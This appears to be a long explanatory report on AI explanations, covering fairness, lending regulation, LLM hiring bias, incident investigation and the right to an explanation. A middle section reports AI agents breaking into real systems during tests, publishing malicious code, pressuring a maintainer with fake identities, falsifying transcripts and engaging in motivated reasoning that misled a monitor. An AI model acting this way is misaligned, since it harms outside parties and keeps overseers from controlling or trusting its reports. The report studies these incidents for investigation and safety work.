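|---|---|
| They help achieve fairness in general | Fairness has several conflicting meanings, and people can fully understand a decision that is unfair |
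| They show whether a model meets a formal measure of fairness | How much a model relies on a protected attribute is a poor guide to group outcomes |
| They reveal the sources of unfairness | The answer depends on assumptions about what counts as unfair, which researchers often leave unstated |
| They help developers reduce unfairness | Removing differences between groups can make a model worse for a minority |
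| They help people judge fairness | Auditors may not need them, and they can mislead people |
| They make people feel that decisions are fair | People can feel this about an unfair model |
| They help people apply their own ideas of fairness | Popular methods often don't provide the information people need |

The objection about formal measures is especially important for feature attribution. Deck and colleagues explain that low reliance on a protected attribute is neither necessary nor sufficient for equal outcomes. In the postcode example, the model that ignores group has very unequal approval rates, while the model that uses group has equal ones.

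Using a protected attribute can make a model fairer. Applicants with more money can pay for coaching and retake a college admissions test, so the same score may mean different things in different groups. A model that takes group into account could adjust for this, although the law sometimes forbids it. An explanation that reveals the use of race or sex is therefore a reason to investigate, but does not by itself prove that the model is unfair.

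Someone can also make an explanation look neutral while the model's decisions stay the same. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a more recent survey, says that post-hoc methods with only black-box access cannot reliably certify that a model is fair. It also distinguishes fair explanations from fair predictions. For example, a model could be equally accurate for two groups but have less faithful explanations for one of them.

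Deck and colleagues' search for articles ended in September 2022, so their survey does not cover most of the work on today's language models. They ask researchers to specify which explanation method they mean, what kind of fairness it serves, how it does so and who benefits, but they don't reject explanation as a tool.

### Explanations designed for a regulator

*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) studies a regulator who wants to reduce racial disparities in lending but can't examine a lender's complex model in full. The regulator can require a simple model, or allow the complex one and place limits on a simple explanation of it.

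The explanation is a linear formula that summarises the model's scores using only a few variables. The regulator sets the weights in that formula, and the lender keeps everything in its model that the formula doesn't cover:

new score = lender's score − lender's summary + regulator's summary

In one example, the lender's summary raised a borrower's predicted risk of default by about 2.6 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the share of accounts that had ever been overdue. The regulator reduced this to about 1.4 points.

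A general explanation uses the variables that best capture the score's overall behaviour, while a targeted one uses those most closely related to the disagreement between regulator and lender. When the disagreement is about racial disparities, these are the strongest proxies for race, meaning the variables that best predict it. Suppose a hiring model uses university degrees and career breaks, and degrees account for most of the variation in its scores. A general explanation would describe the effect of degrees. If women have more career breaks, a regulator concerned about sex discrimination would learn more from a targeted explanation that described the effect of the breaks.

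Blattner and colleagues worked out when the regulator does better by allowing a complex model. Let L be the lender's preferred score and R the regulator's. Let s be the best short summary of the difference L − R, and t the best short summary of R itself. The complex model with a targeted explanation is better for the regulator if

average of (L − R − s)² < average of (R − t)²

Whether the regulator should insist on a simple model depends on how much of the disagreement an explanation would miss and how much the regulator would lose by insisting. If the two parties disagree only about career breaks, one variable captures the whole disagreement. If a good score depends on 50 variables, the regulator may lose a lot by insisting on a simple model. Simple models are better when the disagreement is large and a short explanation can't capture it.

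The researchers tested this on about 300,000 US credit records with 518 variables, none of which was race. They assumed the lender would approve anyone whose predicted chance of repayment was at least 85%. Each explanation and each simple model used five variables. The prediction error is the average squared difference between the predicted chance of repayment and the outcome, which is 1 for repayment and 0 for default.

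| Model | Approval gap in favour of the majority (percentage points) | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no limits | 4.5 | 0.093 |
| Complex, limits on a general explanation | 0.9 | 0.103 |
| Complex, limits on a targeted explanation | Less than 0.1 | 0.103 |
| Simple, chosen by the lender | 1.8 | 0.110 |
| Simple, chosen by the regulator | 1.0 | 0.114 |

With a targeted explanation, the complex model was more accurate than the simple ones and more equal in its approvals. This is evidence against requiring simple models in every case, at least for credit scores with hundreds of inputs. It also shows that a regulator can use explanations to reduce disparities as well as look for them.

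The experiment did not compare targeted explanations with outcome audits, which might have worked just as well. Blattner and colleagues argue that penalties based on results can come late and may punish a lender for bad luck. This is true of penalties based on defaults, but a regulator with group data could compare approval rates before anyone had defaulted. Targeted explanations need group data too, since someone has to find out which variables predict race. The researchers estimated race from names and addresses. Their main data covered only people who had already received a credit card, so the gaps might differ among all applicants.

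### Hiring decisions by language models

A language model can infer race or sex from a name, university or writing style, so removing one column of data won't hide them. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested how this affects hiring. They asked models whether to interview candidates, and changed the names on otherwise identical CVs to suggest different races and sexes. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias.

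In simple tests, these instructions almost eliminated the differences. But when the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. The bias always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. In one test, Mistral Small's racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points. The bias persisted when the researchers removed the phrases about diversity from Meta's description of its culture.

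Small changes to a prompt can have unpredictable effects on bias. Asking three commercial models to reason in writing removed the measurable racial bias in one setting, but the bias returned when the instructions said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. A company could therefore run an outcome audit, find no bias and still deploy a biased system if its test prompts were simpler than the real ones.

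Comparing decisions on matched CVs revealed a bias that could not have been found by reading the written reasoning. Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and neither check found race or gender mentioned as a reason. They also examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender. The model never acknowledged either factor and gave neutral-sounding reasons for its decisions.

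Karvonen and Marks then changed the models' internal activity. For race, the method works as follows:

1. Run the model on texts that differ in the race they suggest, and average its internal activity for each group.
2. Use the difference between the averages to find a direction, u, that separates the groups.
3. Measure how far each group's average lies along u, and call the midpoint b.
4. While the model is reading a CV, move its activity to that midpoint.

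For activity v, the last step is

v′ = v − (v · u − b) × u

where v · u is how far v lies along the direction. If the averages for the two groups are 1 and 3, then b is 2. A CV that produces a value of 3.4 has 1.4 subtracted along that direction, and one that produces 0.8 has 1.2 added, so both end up at 2. The rest of the activity stays the same. The researchers did this for race and gender together, in every layer of the model.

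On four models with public weights, the intervention usually reduced the bias to under 1 percentage point, and always to under 2.5. In settings where the models had not been biased, average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 0.5 points for two of the models, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the two versions of Gemma 3.

The researchers had found the directions using short invented texts, but the intervention also worked on real CVs. Neutralising the direction for race reduced the bias even when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni group from a historically Black university, such as Howard or Morehouse. This is good evidence that the models had inferred race and used it, and were not just responding to the prestige or location that a university's name can also suggest.

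To do the same, an employer would need access to the model's internal activity, which companies usually don't give to customers who use their models online. It would also have to know which attributes to neutralise. Karvonen and Marks studied only two racial groups and two genders, and left out detailed job descriptions. Nguyen and Tan had earlier reduced racial bias in two smaller models by only about half, and their method worked poorly when the prompt was reworded. An employer using such an intervention would therefore still need to compare the model's decisions on matched CVs, using its own prompts and job descriptions.

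## Investigating failures and incidents

An audit for discrimination compares many decisions, but accident investigators may have only one to study. They need to know what caused it and whether it could happen again. How much they can find out depends largely on what the system recorded and whether they can rerun it.

### The last seconds before a crash

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its investigation in 2019 as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The car's software had logged each object it detected, along with the object's classification and predicted path. Investigators used this log to work out how the software had classified Herzberg in the last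 six seconds before the crash.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Standing still, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's path; the car plans to steer around it |
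| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path, too late to steer around; braking held back for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The car begins to slow and sounds an alert |

Whenever the software reclassified an object, it ignored the object's earlier positions when predicting its path. As a result, it often treated Herzberg as stationary after reclassifying her, although she was walking steadily across the road. Its developers had also not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The one-second delay before braking was meant to prevent sudden stops after false alarms.

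Investigators could explain the failure because they learned the rules that connected the labels in the log to predictions and braking. Without those rules, the log would have been only a list of changing labels. They did not need to know why the software classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle, because the rule about earlier positions would have caused problems after any change of label.

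Uber later replayed the recorded sensor data through revised software, which would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is good evidence that the original software was at fault, although Uber had changed several things at once and so could not tell how much each change mattered. In its broader finding of probable cause, the NTSB named the human operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone, and also blamed Uber's safety procedures and its supervision of operators.

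The car had a useful log because its software worked in stages and its developers chose to save each stage's result. A single network that turned camera images directly into steering would have had no classifications to save. Developers therefore have a practical reason to write explanation requirements before building a system.

Investigators also need the system itself. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes how two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI for six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts but could not question the main model involved, and Henry found no sign in the published reports that anyone had examined its internal activity. METR also found that the agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the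 transcripts it evaluated. Developers should therefore keep a copy of the model and store its records where it can't edit them.

### Anthropic's change of mind

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to find a piece of data on a fictional company's network. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but the people running the tests had misconfigured them and left that access open.

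Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository and then entered a real company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company with almost the same name as its fictional target. An internal research model lost contact with its target and broke into an unrelated system while looking for it. Anthropic found an earlier incident in August, involving a version of Claude Opus 4.6, but has not studied it as deeply.

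In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models' written reasoning regularly referred to the internet as a simulation. It withdrew this interpretation in September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" when its only evidence was what Claude had written. Anthropic now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and were reckless in pursuing their task.

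### Reading and questioning

Anthropic's researchers began by reading the models' reasoning alongside their actions. Mythos 5 often explained away signs that it was on the real internet. For example, when security companies' scanners installed its software, it described them as actors in the exercise.

To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise such signs at all, the researchers showed each piece of evidence by itself to a fresh copy of the model. The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had called about 1% of the evidence real and 72% simulated, and hadn't addressed whether the rest was real. The comparison isn't quite equal, because the researchers asked the copies directly and nobody had asked the original. But that can't explain why the original, when it did make a judgement, almost always called the evidence simulated. Something in the preceding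 context had changed how the model interpreted the evidence.

The researchers also stopped the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it said they might in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published the software, it almost never did. The rate rose back to about 40% after the test software condensed the transcript into a summary, which again suggests that the model's confidence came partly from the accumulated text.

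Mythos 5's answers also depended on who it was told would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers and in 27% of those the researchers described as private notes. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time. These contradictions show that some of the answers were not honest reports of a fixed belief, but not which ones.

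Opus 4.7, by contrast, usually said that its target was a real company that it had permission to attack. When the researchers asked who had given permission, it always admitted that nobody had.

### Running the incident again

Questions can establish what affects a model's answers. To find out what affected its actions, the researchers did the following:

1. Choose a point in the transcript shortly before a harmful action.
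2. Change one thing in the text, such as a clue that the target is real.
3. Let the model continue many times from the edited text and many times from the original. In longer runs, another Claude model invents the responses of outside systems.
4. Compare how often the model takes the harmful action.

| Model | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Clues that the internet is real | Says the target may be real in 88% of runs, up from 11%; acts outside the test environment in about 45% either way |
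| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the server is on the public internet | Never publishes the software by the original route |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the permitted targets immediately before the action | Stops in 90% of runs |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder three turns earlier | Stops in 40% |
| Research model | The real company's name replaced by a fictional one | Stops in 0%, down from 5.5% |
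| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company is real and years old | Acts on the target in 67%, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice from the target's system forbidding access | Acts on the target in 23%, mostly by reading data |
| Opus 4.7 | An instruction that access is prohibited | Acts on the target in 0% |

Opus 4.7 responded to evidence about permission but not to evidence about whether the company was real. This supports the answers it had given when questioned and gives developers something specific to correct.

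The results for Mythos 5 are more troubling. Clues that the internet was real changed what it wrote but barely changed what it did, so its earlier statements that everything was simulated were probably not the reason it kept going. It changed course only when the text made it unmistakable that the internet was real. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the software in 22% of runs. The reminder's effect faded, which suggests that a few turns of the model's own activity could outweigh an instruction.

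Re-runs also have weaknesses. The model may detect that the outside systems' responses are invented. Its input also still includes its own earlier harmful steps, which may make it more likely to take further ones.

### Examining internal activity

Anthropic also looked for differences between what the models wrote and their internal activity. One tool, the natural language autoencoder, describes this activity in words, and the company had also used it in its checks before release. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) explains that training rewards descriptions from which a second language model can rebuild the activity, so it does not directly reward accuracy. The other tool, the template lens, measures how closely the activity resembles the model's usual activity just before a particular word.

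Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated at 234 actions, and at 44 of these (19%) the autoencoder's description indicated that something was real. In sentences that described the environment as simulated, the template lens picked up words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in similar text. Both results could reflect doubts the model did not write down.

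The autoencoder also described some of the model's answers as rationalisations, for instance as building a justification for continuing. It did so consistently for 103 of 2,430 answers in which the model called its actions harmless. But the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the description may only have restated the text. Anthropic considers the evidence from internal activity inconclusive by itself and only weakly suggestive of a mismatch. It also found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading.

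### No single root cause

Even a convincing account of what happened in a transcript doesn't explain how the model came to behave that way. Anthropic searched the training records of Mythos 5 and found milder cases of biased reasoning, such as arguing that a forbidden shortcut was technically allowed. These cases fell from 3.4% of episodes to 2.0% during training, which is evidence that training was not steadily rewarding them.

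In about 0.025% of episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying that a website or application was simulated. The claim was correct in those episodes, because many training tasks use simulations. Anthropic suggests that such tasks may have inclined its models to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure.

The best evidence about training came from an experiment with tasks that reward a model for accepting that it can't finish them. Anthropic had prepared such tasks but didn't use them to train the final version of Mythos 5, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. After the incidents, it took a copy saved midway through training and trained it with a wider range of these tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, the typical score for biased reasoning was 2 for the retrained copy and 4 for the released model. Anthropic now considers leaving the tasks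 out a mistake. The experiment shows that this training can reduce biased reasoning, but it doesn't show where the bias came from, and Anthropic could not identify a single root cause.

Audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. When it built one afterwards, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The automated tester was trying to provoke such actions, so the figure is probably higher than it would be in ordinary tests. Still, the fault was easy to produce once people knew what to test for. White-box methods had not revealed it in advance either.

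### The AI Security Institute's own incident

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, also found in July 2026 that models had acted against real people during its tests. This time the testers had deliberately allowed internet access. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, unsanctioned actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of the 10, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes.

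UK AISI was more careful than Anthropic had been in July. It wrote that it could not yet be certain when the agent had understood that its actions were real. Its researchers then ran experiments to investigate this and published them in October in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026).

When a long task fills the space available for text, the model continues from a summary of its earlier work. Järviniemi and colleagues edited that summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They either let the model continue from each edited summary with simulated tools or asked it about the maintainer. After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the task. But when they let it continue, it attacked in every run they observed, even after 16 edits.

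They then added a section telling the model not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%. The instruction had a large effect, as plain statements did in Anthropic's experiments. Järviniemi and colleagues note that such instructions would normally be in the prompt rather than a summary.

The researchers also examined the model's arguments. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants. A human who used such an assistant would have the same file, so it wasn't evidence either way. They listed 15 types of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability probably doesn't explain them.

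Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 probably engaged in "motivated reasoning" that favoured finishing its task. The one-sided errors are slightly weaker evidence than they seem, because a bad argument for a true conclusion is easier to overlook. The gap between answers and actions is stronger evidence, and it appeared in six of the seven models they tested. They suggest that alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they would need details of the training to test this.

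In a further set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% or less for Anthropic's later models. The later models were also much more likely to mention that they might be in an alignment test, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. Their lower rate of attempts may therefore be partly or wholly due to their recognising the test.

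### Why written reasoning can differ from the computation

A language model writes one token at a time. To choose each token, it passes the text so far through all its layers, and only the chosen token appears in the output. The model can therefore reach a conclusion inside those layers and act on it without writing it down. When a problem takes more steps than the model can complete internally, it has to write some of them out so that later passes can build on them. But if training rewards only the final result, the written steps only have to be useful, and they may leave out part of the model's reasoning.

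The incident experiments show that the connection between a model's written reasoning and its actions varies. When Anthropic began the research model's reasoning with a statement that its environment was real, the model stopped in every run. When the statement said that the environment was simulated, the model never stopped, so its written reasoning could clearly affect what it did. In Mythos 5, however, evidence that changed the written reasoning had hardly any effect on the actions.

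A biased account can also mislead the people and systems that rely on it. One of Anthropic's monitors, a language model that reviews transcripts for dangerous behaviour, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the reasoning led it to treat them as if nothing real was at stake. It flagged about 50% when researchers removed only the reasoning. But in the research model's case, the monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model had not written about the harm it was causing, so removing all written reasoning would make some failures harder to find.

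Newer models may reveal less of their reasoning in writing. Lindsey reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### New priorities at Anthropic

Lindsey gives this loss of visibility as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its focus. The team used to aim mainly to understand neural networks fully by breaking them down into understandable parts. It now gives more weight to research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and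 generalise. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier.

Lindsey's other main reason is the growing number of incidents. Investigators often want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and what in its context influenced the decision, and Lindsey considers these natural questions for interpretability. Interpretability methods have not yet met this need. In the September assessment, evidence from internal activity agreed with the other findings but did not settle any question they had left open.

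### Testing a cause

Investigators test a causal claim by changing the supposed cause, keeping everything else as similar as they can, and checking whether the failure still occurs.

| Method | What investigators change | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Reading logs or written reasoning | Nothing | What the system recorded, and possible causes |
| Follow-up questions | The question | What influences the model's answers |
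| Re-running an edited transcript | A piece of the text | Whether that text influences the action |
| Describing internal activity | Nothing | What the activity may represent |
| Steering | The internal activity | Whether that activity influences the action |
| Retraining from a saved copy | Part of the training | Whether that part influences the tendency |

Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But for questions of cause, re-runs deserve more weight. Reading the reasoning had led the company to its mistaken claim in July, and re-runs provided much of the evidence against it. The four methods in its assessment did not include steering. Weakening the activity that seemed to represent "this is real" would have directly tested whether that activity affected Mythos 5's behavior.

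Re-runs measure a tendency, so they can't fully explain a single event. The research model stopped its attack after recognising a real company's name, and it cited the name in its reasoning as the cause. The re-runs support this, since the model never stopped when the name was fictional. But with the real name, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in each further stretch of ten actions, it would have had a roughly even chance of stopping within 120 actions. If the stretches were not independent, it might have continued indefinitely, and Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

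## Contesting decisions about people

Anthropic could rerun an incident many times to find out what had influenced its models. Someone whom a lender turns down usually sees a single decision, can't rerun the system and wants to do something about the result. They may have one of three needs:

- to correct an error, such as a missed payment that they in fact made on time
- to challenge a decision that used accurate data but seems unlawful or unreasonable
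- to get a different result next time

People may need different explanations depending on what they want to do about a decision. To correct an error, they have to know which data the system used. To challenge the decision, they need its reasons, a standard to judge those reasons by and someone with the power to change the outcome. To get a different result, they need to know what they could change themselves.

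### Finding the nearest change

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed that organisations should give counterfactual explanations to anyone who asks about an automated decision. In the paper's example, a lender tells an applicant with an income of £30,000 that it would have offered the loan at £45,000. This doesn't require the lender to describe how its model works, or the applicant to understand it.

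To find a counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues keep the model's weights fixed and adjust the applicant's data until the output changes. They look for the altered data x′ that minimise

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real data, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered data, and y′ is the output the applicant wants. The first part penalises missing that target, and the second penalises moving far from the real data. The search begins with a low value of λ and raises it until the output is close enough to the target.

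For the distance, they suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The sum runs over all the inputs. MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is a typical person's distance from the median value of input k. Dividing by it makes a change count as small if people commonly differ by that much. Using this measure also tends to leave most inputs unchanged, so the explanation is short.

The loan applicant from the earlier example scored −4 under the formula 2 × income + 1 × years employed − 3 × missed payments, and needed 0. Suppose every MAD is one unit and only income may change. If income rises by t units, the search minimises λ(2t − 4)² + t. With λ = 1, the best t is 1.875, which gives a score of −0.25, so the applicant is refused again. With λ = 10, the best t is 1.9875 and the score is −0.025. As λ grows, the best t approaches 2, which would give the required score of 0.

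If the search could change any input, it would reduce missed payments by 1⅓, because they have the largest weight, but missed payments can only be whole numbers. Wachter and colleagues had a similar problem when they coded race as 0 or 1 and the search returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4. They solved it by fixing race at each permitted value in turn, running the search, and keeping the result closer to the original input.

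If one unit of missed payments is one payment, the applicant has several options:

| Change | New score | Distance | Could the applicant make it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fewer missed payment and half a unit more income | 0 | 1.5 | Only if a record is wrong |
| Two more units of income | 0 | 2 | Perhaps |
| Two fewer missed payments | 2 | 2 | Only if the records are wrong |
| One more unit of income and two more units of years employed | 0 | 3 | Perhaps, in time |
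| Four more units of years employed | 0 | 4 | Only by waiting |

### True explanations and usable advice

Every row of the table is true of the lender's formula, but the applicant can't make the smallest change, because they can't undo past payments. Wachter and colleagues recognise that the smallest change may not be the most helpful, and that a good choice depends partly on which facts a person can alter.

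The rows about missed payments are still useful to someone who suspects an error. If the applicant made both payments on time, correcting the records would raise the score to 2 and reverse the decision. If only one record is wrong, the corrected score is −1 and the lender would still refuse. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to correct inaccurate data about themselves. But Wachter and colleagues point out that organisations don't have to specify which records most influenced a decision, so without a counterfactual to narrow the search, a person might have to check tens of thousands of items.

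Raising income is the better advice for next time. The feature attributions from the earlier example would not have made this obvious. They gave income +2 and missed payments −6, so an applicant might conclude that income was already high enough and that only the missed payments mattered. An attribution describes what produced the score, but an applicant who wants a higher score needs to know which changes could raise it.

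Even advice about income can fail, because the method changes one input and holds the others constant, while in life they often change together. If the applicant earns two more units by moving to a new employer, and the move lowers years employed by one unit, the new score is −1. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but they chose not to require a model of cause and effect because building an accurate one and explaining it to the public would be very difficult.

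The lender may also change its model. If it raised the penalty for each missed payment from 3 to 4, an applicant who had gained the two units of income would score −2. Wachter and colleagues suggest that a lender could promise in a contract to approve anyone who meets the stated conditions within a set period. They also say the lender should either compute counterfactuals when it makes the decision or keep a copy of the model, since a later version might produce different counterfactuals.

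### Choosing among several answers

When several counterfactuals are true, whoever selects them has some control over what the applicant learns. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They then searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. For one black student with an exam score of 28, the nearest counterfactual raised the score to 33.5 and changed the student's race to white. The final explanations never proposed changing a white student's race.

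The student could not act on that explanation, but it would be an excellent reason to challenge the prediction. A law school that considered only changes to exam scores could probably have found a different true counterfactual that did not mention race. A student who learned that race mattered would have evidence that it affected one prediction, but counterfactuals can't measure the disparity between groups.

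Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people a varied but limited set of counterfactuals. Each counterfactual reveals a little more about the model. A competitor could work out from the table above that the lender gives income twice the weight of years employed. Applicants could also use a long list to game the system.

Counterfactuals for one model can't show whether another reasonable model would have decided differently. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that people need this information too. It uses the term predictive multiplicity for cases where models that perform about equally well disagree about a particular person. Suppose the lender could have used 3 × income + 1 × years employed − 1.5 × missed payments, and that this formula predicted past repayments just as well. The applicant would have scored 0 and received the loan. This gives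 the applicant a ground for challenging the refusal even if all the data are right and the lender applied its own formula correctly.

Other challenges are about whether a reason is good enough. An applicant who missed two payments while in hospital might accept that the data and the formula are correct, but object to treating those payments as a sign of unreliability. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) argues that credit law should put justification ahead of explanation because focusing on the algorithm can leave out the social setting of the decision.

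### The right to an explanation in Europe

In 2017 Wachter and colleagues argued that the GDPR contained no legally binding right to an explanation. The word "explanation" appears only in Recital 71, in the regulation's non-binding introduction. The binding articles entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, which Wachter and colleagues read as a general overview, not the reasons for one decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a six-year academic debate in which Goodman and Flaxman argued that there was such a right.

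An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet Austria had not given her meaningful information about the logic involved, and a second court asked what the firm had to provide. The EU's highest court largely settled that question on February 27, 2025.

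*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling, lists the main requirements. The organisation must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to include a counterfactual, which describes how far different data would have changed the result. If the organisation claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

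The ruling therefore supports counterfactuals but probably doesn't allow an organisation to give only those. Telling the loan applicant "two more units of income" would not reveal that the lender also used years employed. The words "actually applied" also suggest that a plausible reconstruction of the procedure would not be enough if it differed from the real one.

An explanation doesn't guarantee a useful review. The GDPR lets people contest certain decisions made without human involvement, but Wachter and colleagues found that it left open how those decisions should be reviewed. A reviewer might decide the case afresh, decide it with the algorithm's help, or check the data and rerun the system. The organisation might also issue another fully automated decision. If a reviewer starts afresh and ignores the algorithm, an explanation of its output has little effect on the new decision.

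Article 86 of the EU AI Act also covers decisions that people make based on an AI system's output. It applies to most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit assessment. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and they consider those effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

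It is unclear whether people can use this right yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) postponed the main rules for these high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, but it did not amend Article 86 or list it among the postponed provisions. The Act's general starting date is still August 2026, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows, so on a literal reading Article 86 already applies.

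A lender could argue otherwise, because the provisions that define a high-risk system are among those postponed, and the amendment does not settle the question. The amended Act also exempts most high-risk systems already in use when those provisions take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. The amendment also delays the duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them, so for now some people may not know to ask about it. The GDPR, and with it the 2025 ruling, applies in the meantime. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm's marked-up text of the Act, still contains the clause that leaves the GDPR unaffected.

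### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons or tell them they can request those reasons. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the position that lenders who use complex models still have to give specific reasons, even if they can't easily understand the models.

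The CFPB withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents, in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). Lenders still have the same legal duty, because it comes from the Act. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Rescinds Dozens of Regulatory Guidance Documents in Major Regulatory Shift* (2025) notes the bureau's view that guidance is generally non-binding and creates no substantive rights. The article also reports that the CFPB was reducing enforcement. Lenders therefore have less official advice on how to meet the duty and probably less risk of a penalty if they don't.

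A US notice could give the loan applicant "missed payments" as the main reason for refusal. That would give them reason to check their credit record, but it would not show how far they were from approval, or that two more units of income would have been enough. The duty to give reasons therefore helps people correct an error more than it helps them plan another application.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

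Between 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax administration wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of fraudulently claiming childcare benefits. It demanded the full amount back, often tens of thousands of euros, and drove many families into severe financial hardship.

For part of that time, the administration used a risk model to select applications for officials to check. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model had used whether applicants were Dutch nationals as an indicator of risk, and that this was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International later reported that the officials received no information about why the model had given the selected applications high scores.

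A faithful explanation at this stage could have shown a parent that the administration would not have selected their application if they had been Dutch. This would have given the parent direct evidence of unlawful treatment, and any official who saw it a reason to doubt the selection. As with the law student, the explanation would have helped the parent challenge the decision, though it would have been useless as advice. Its value would also have depended on which counterfactual the administration disclosed, since changing some other input might also have lowered the score enough to avoid selection.

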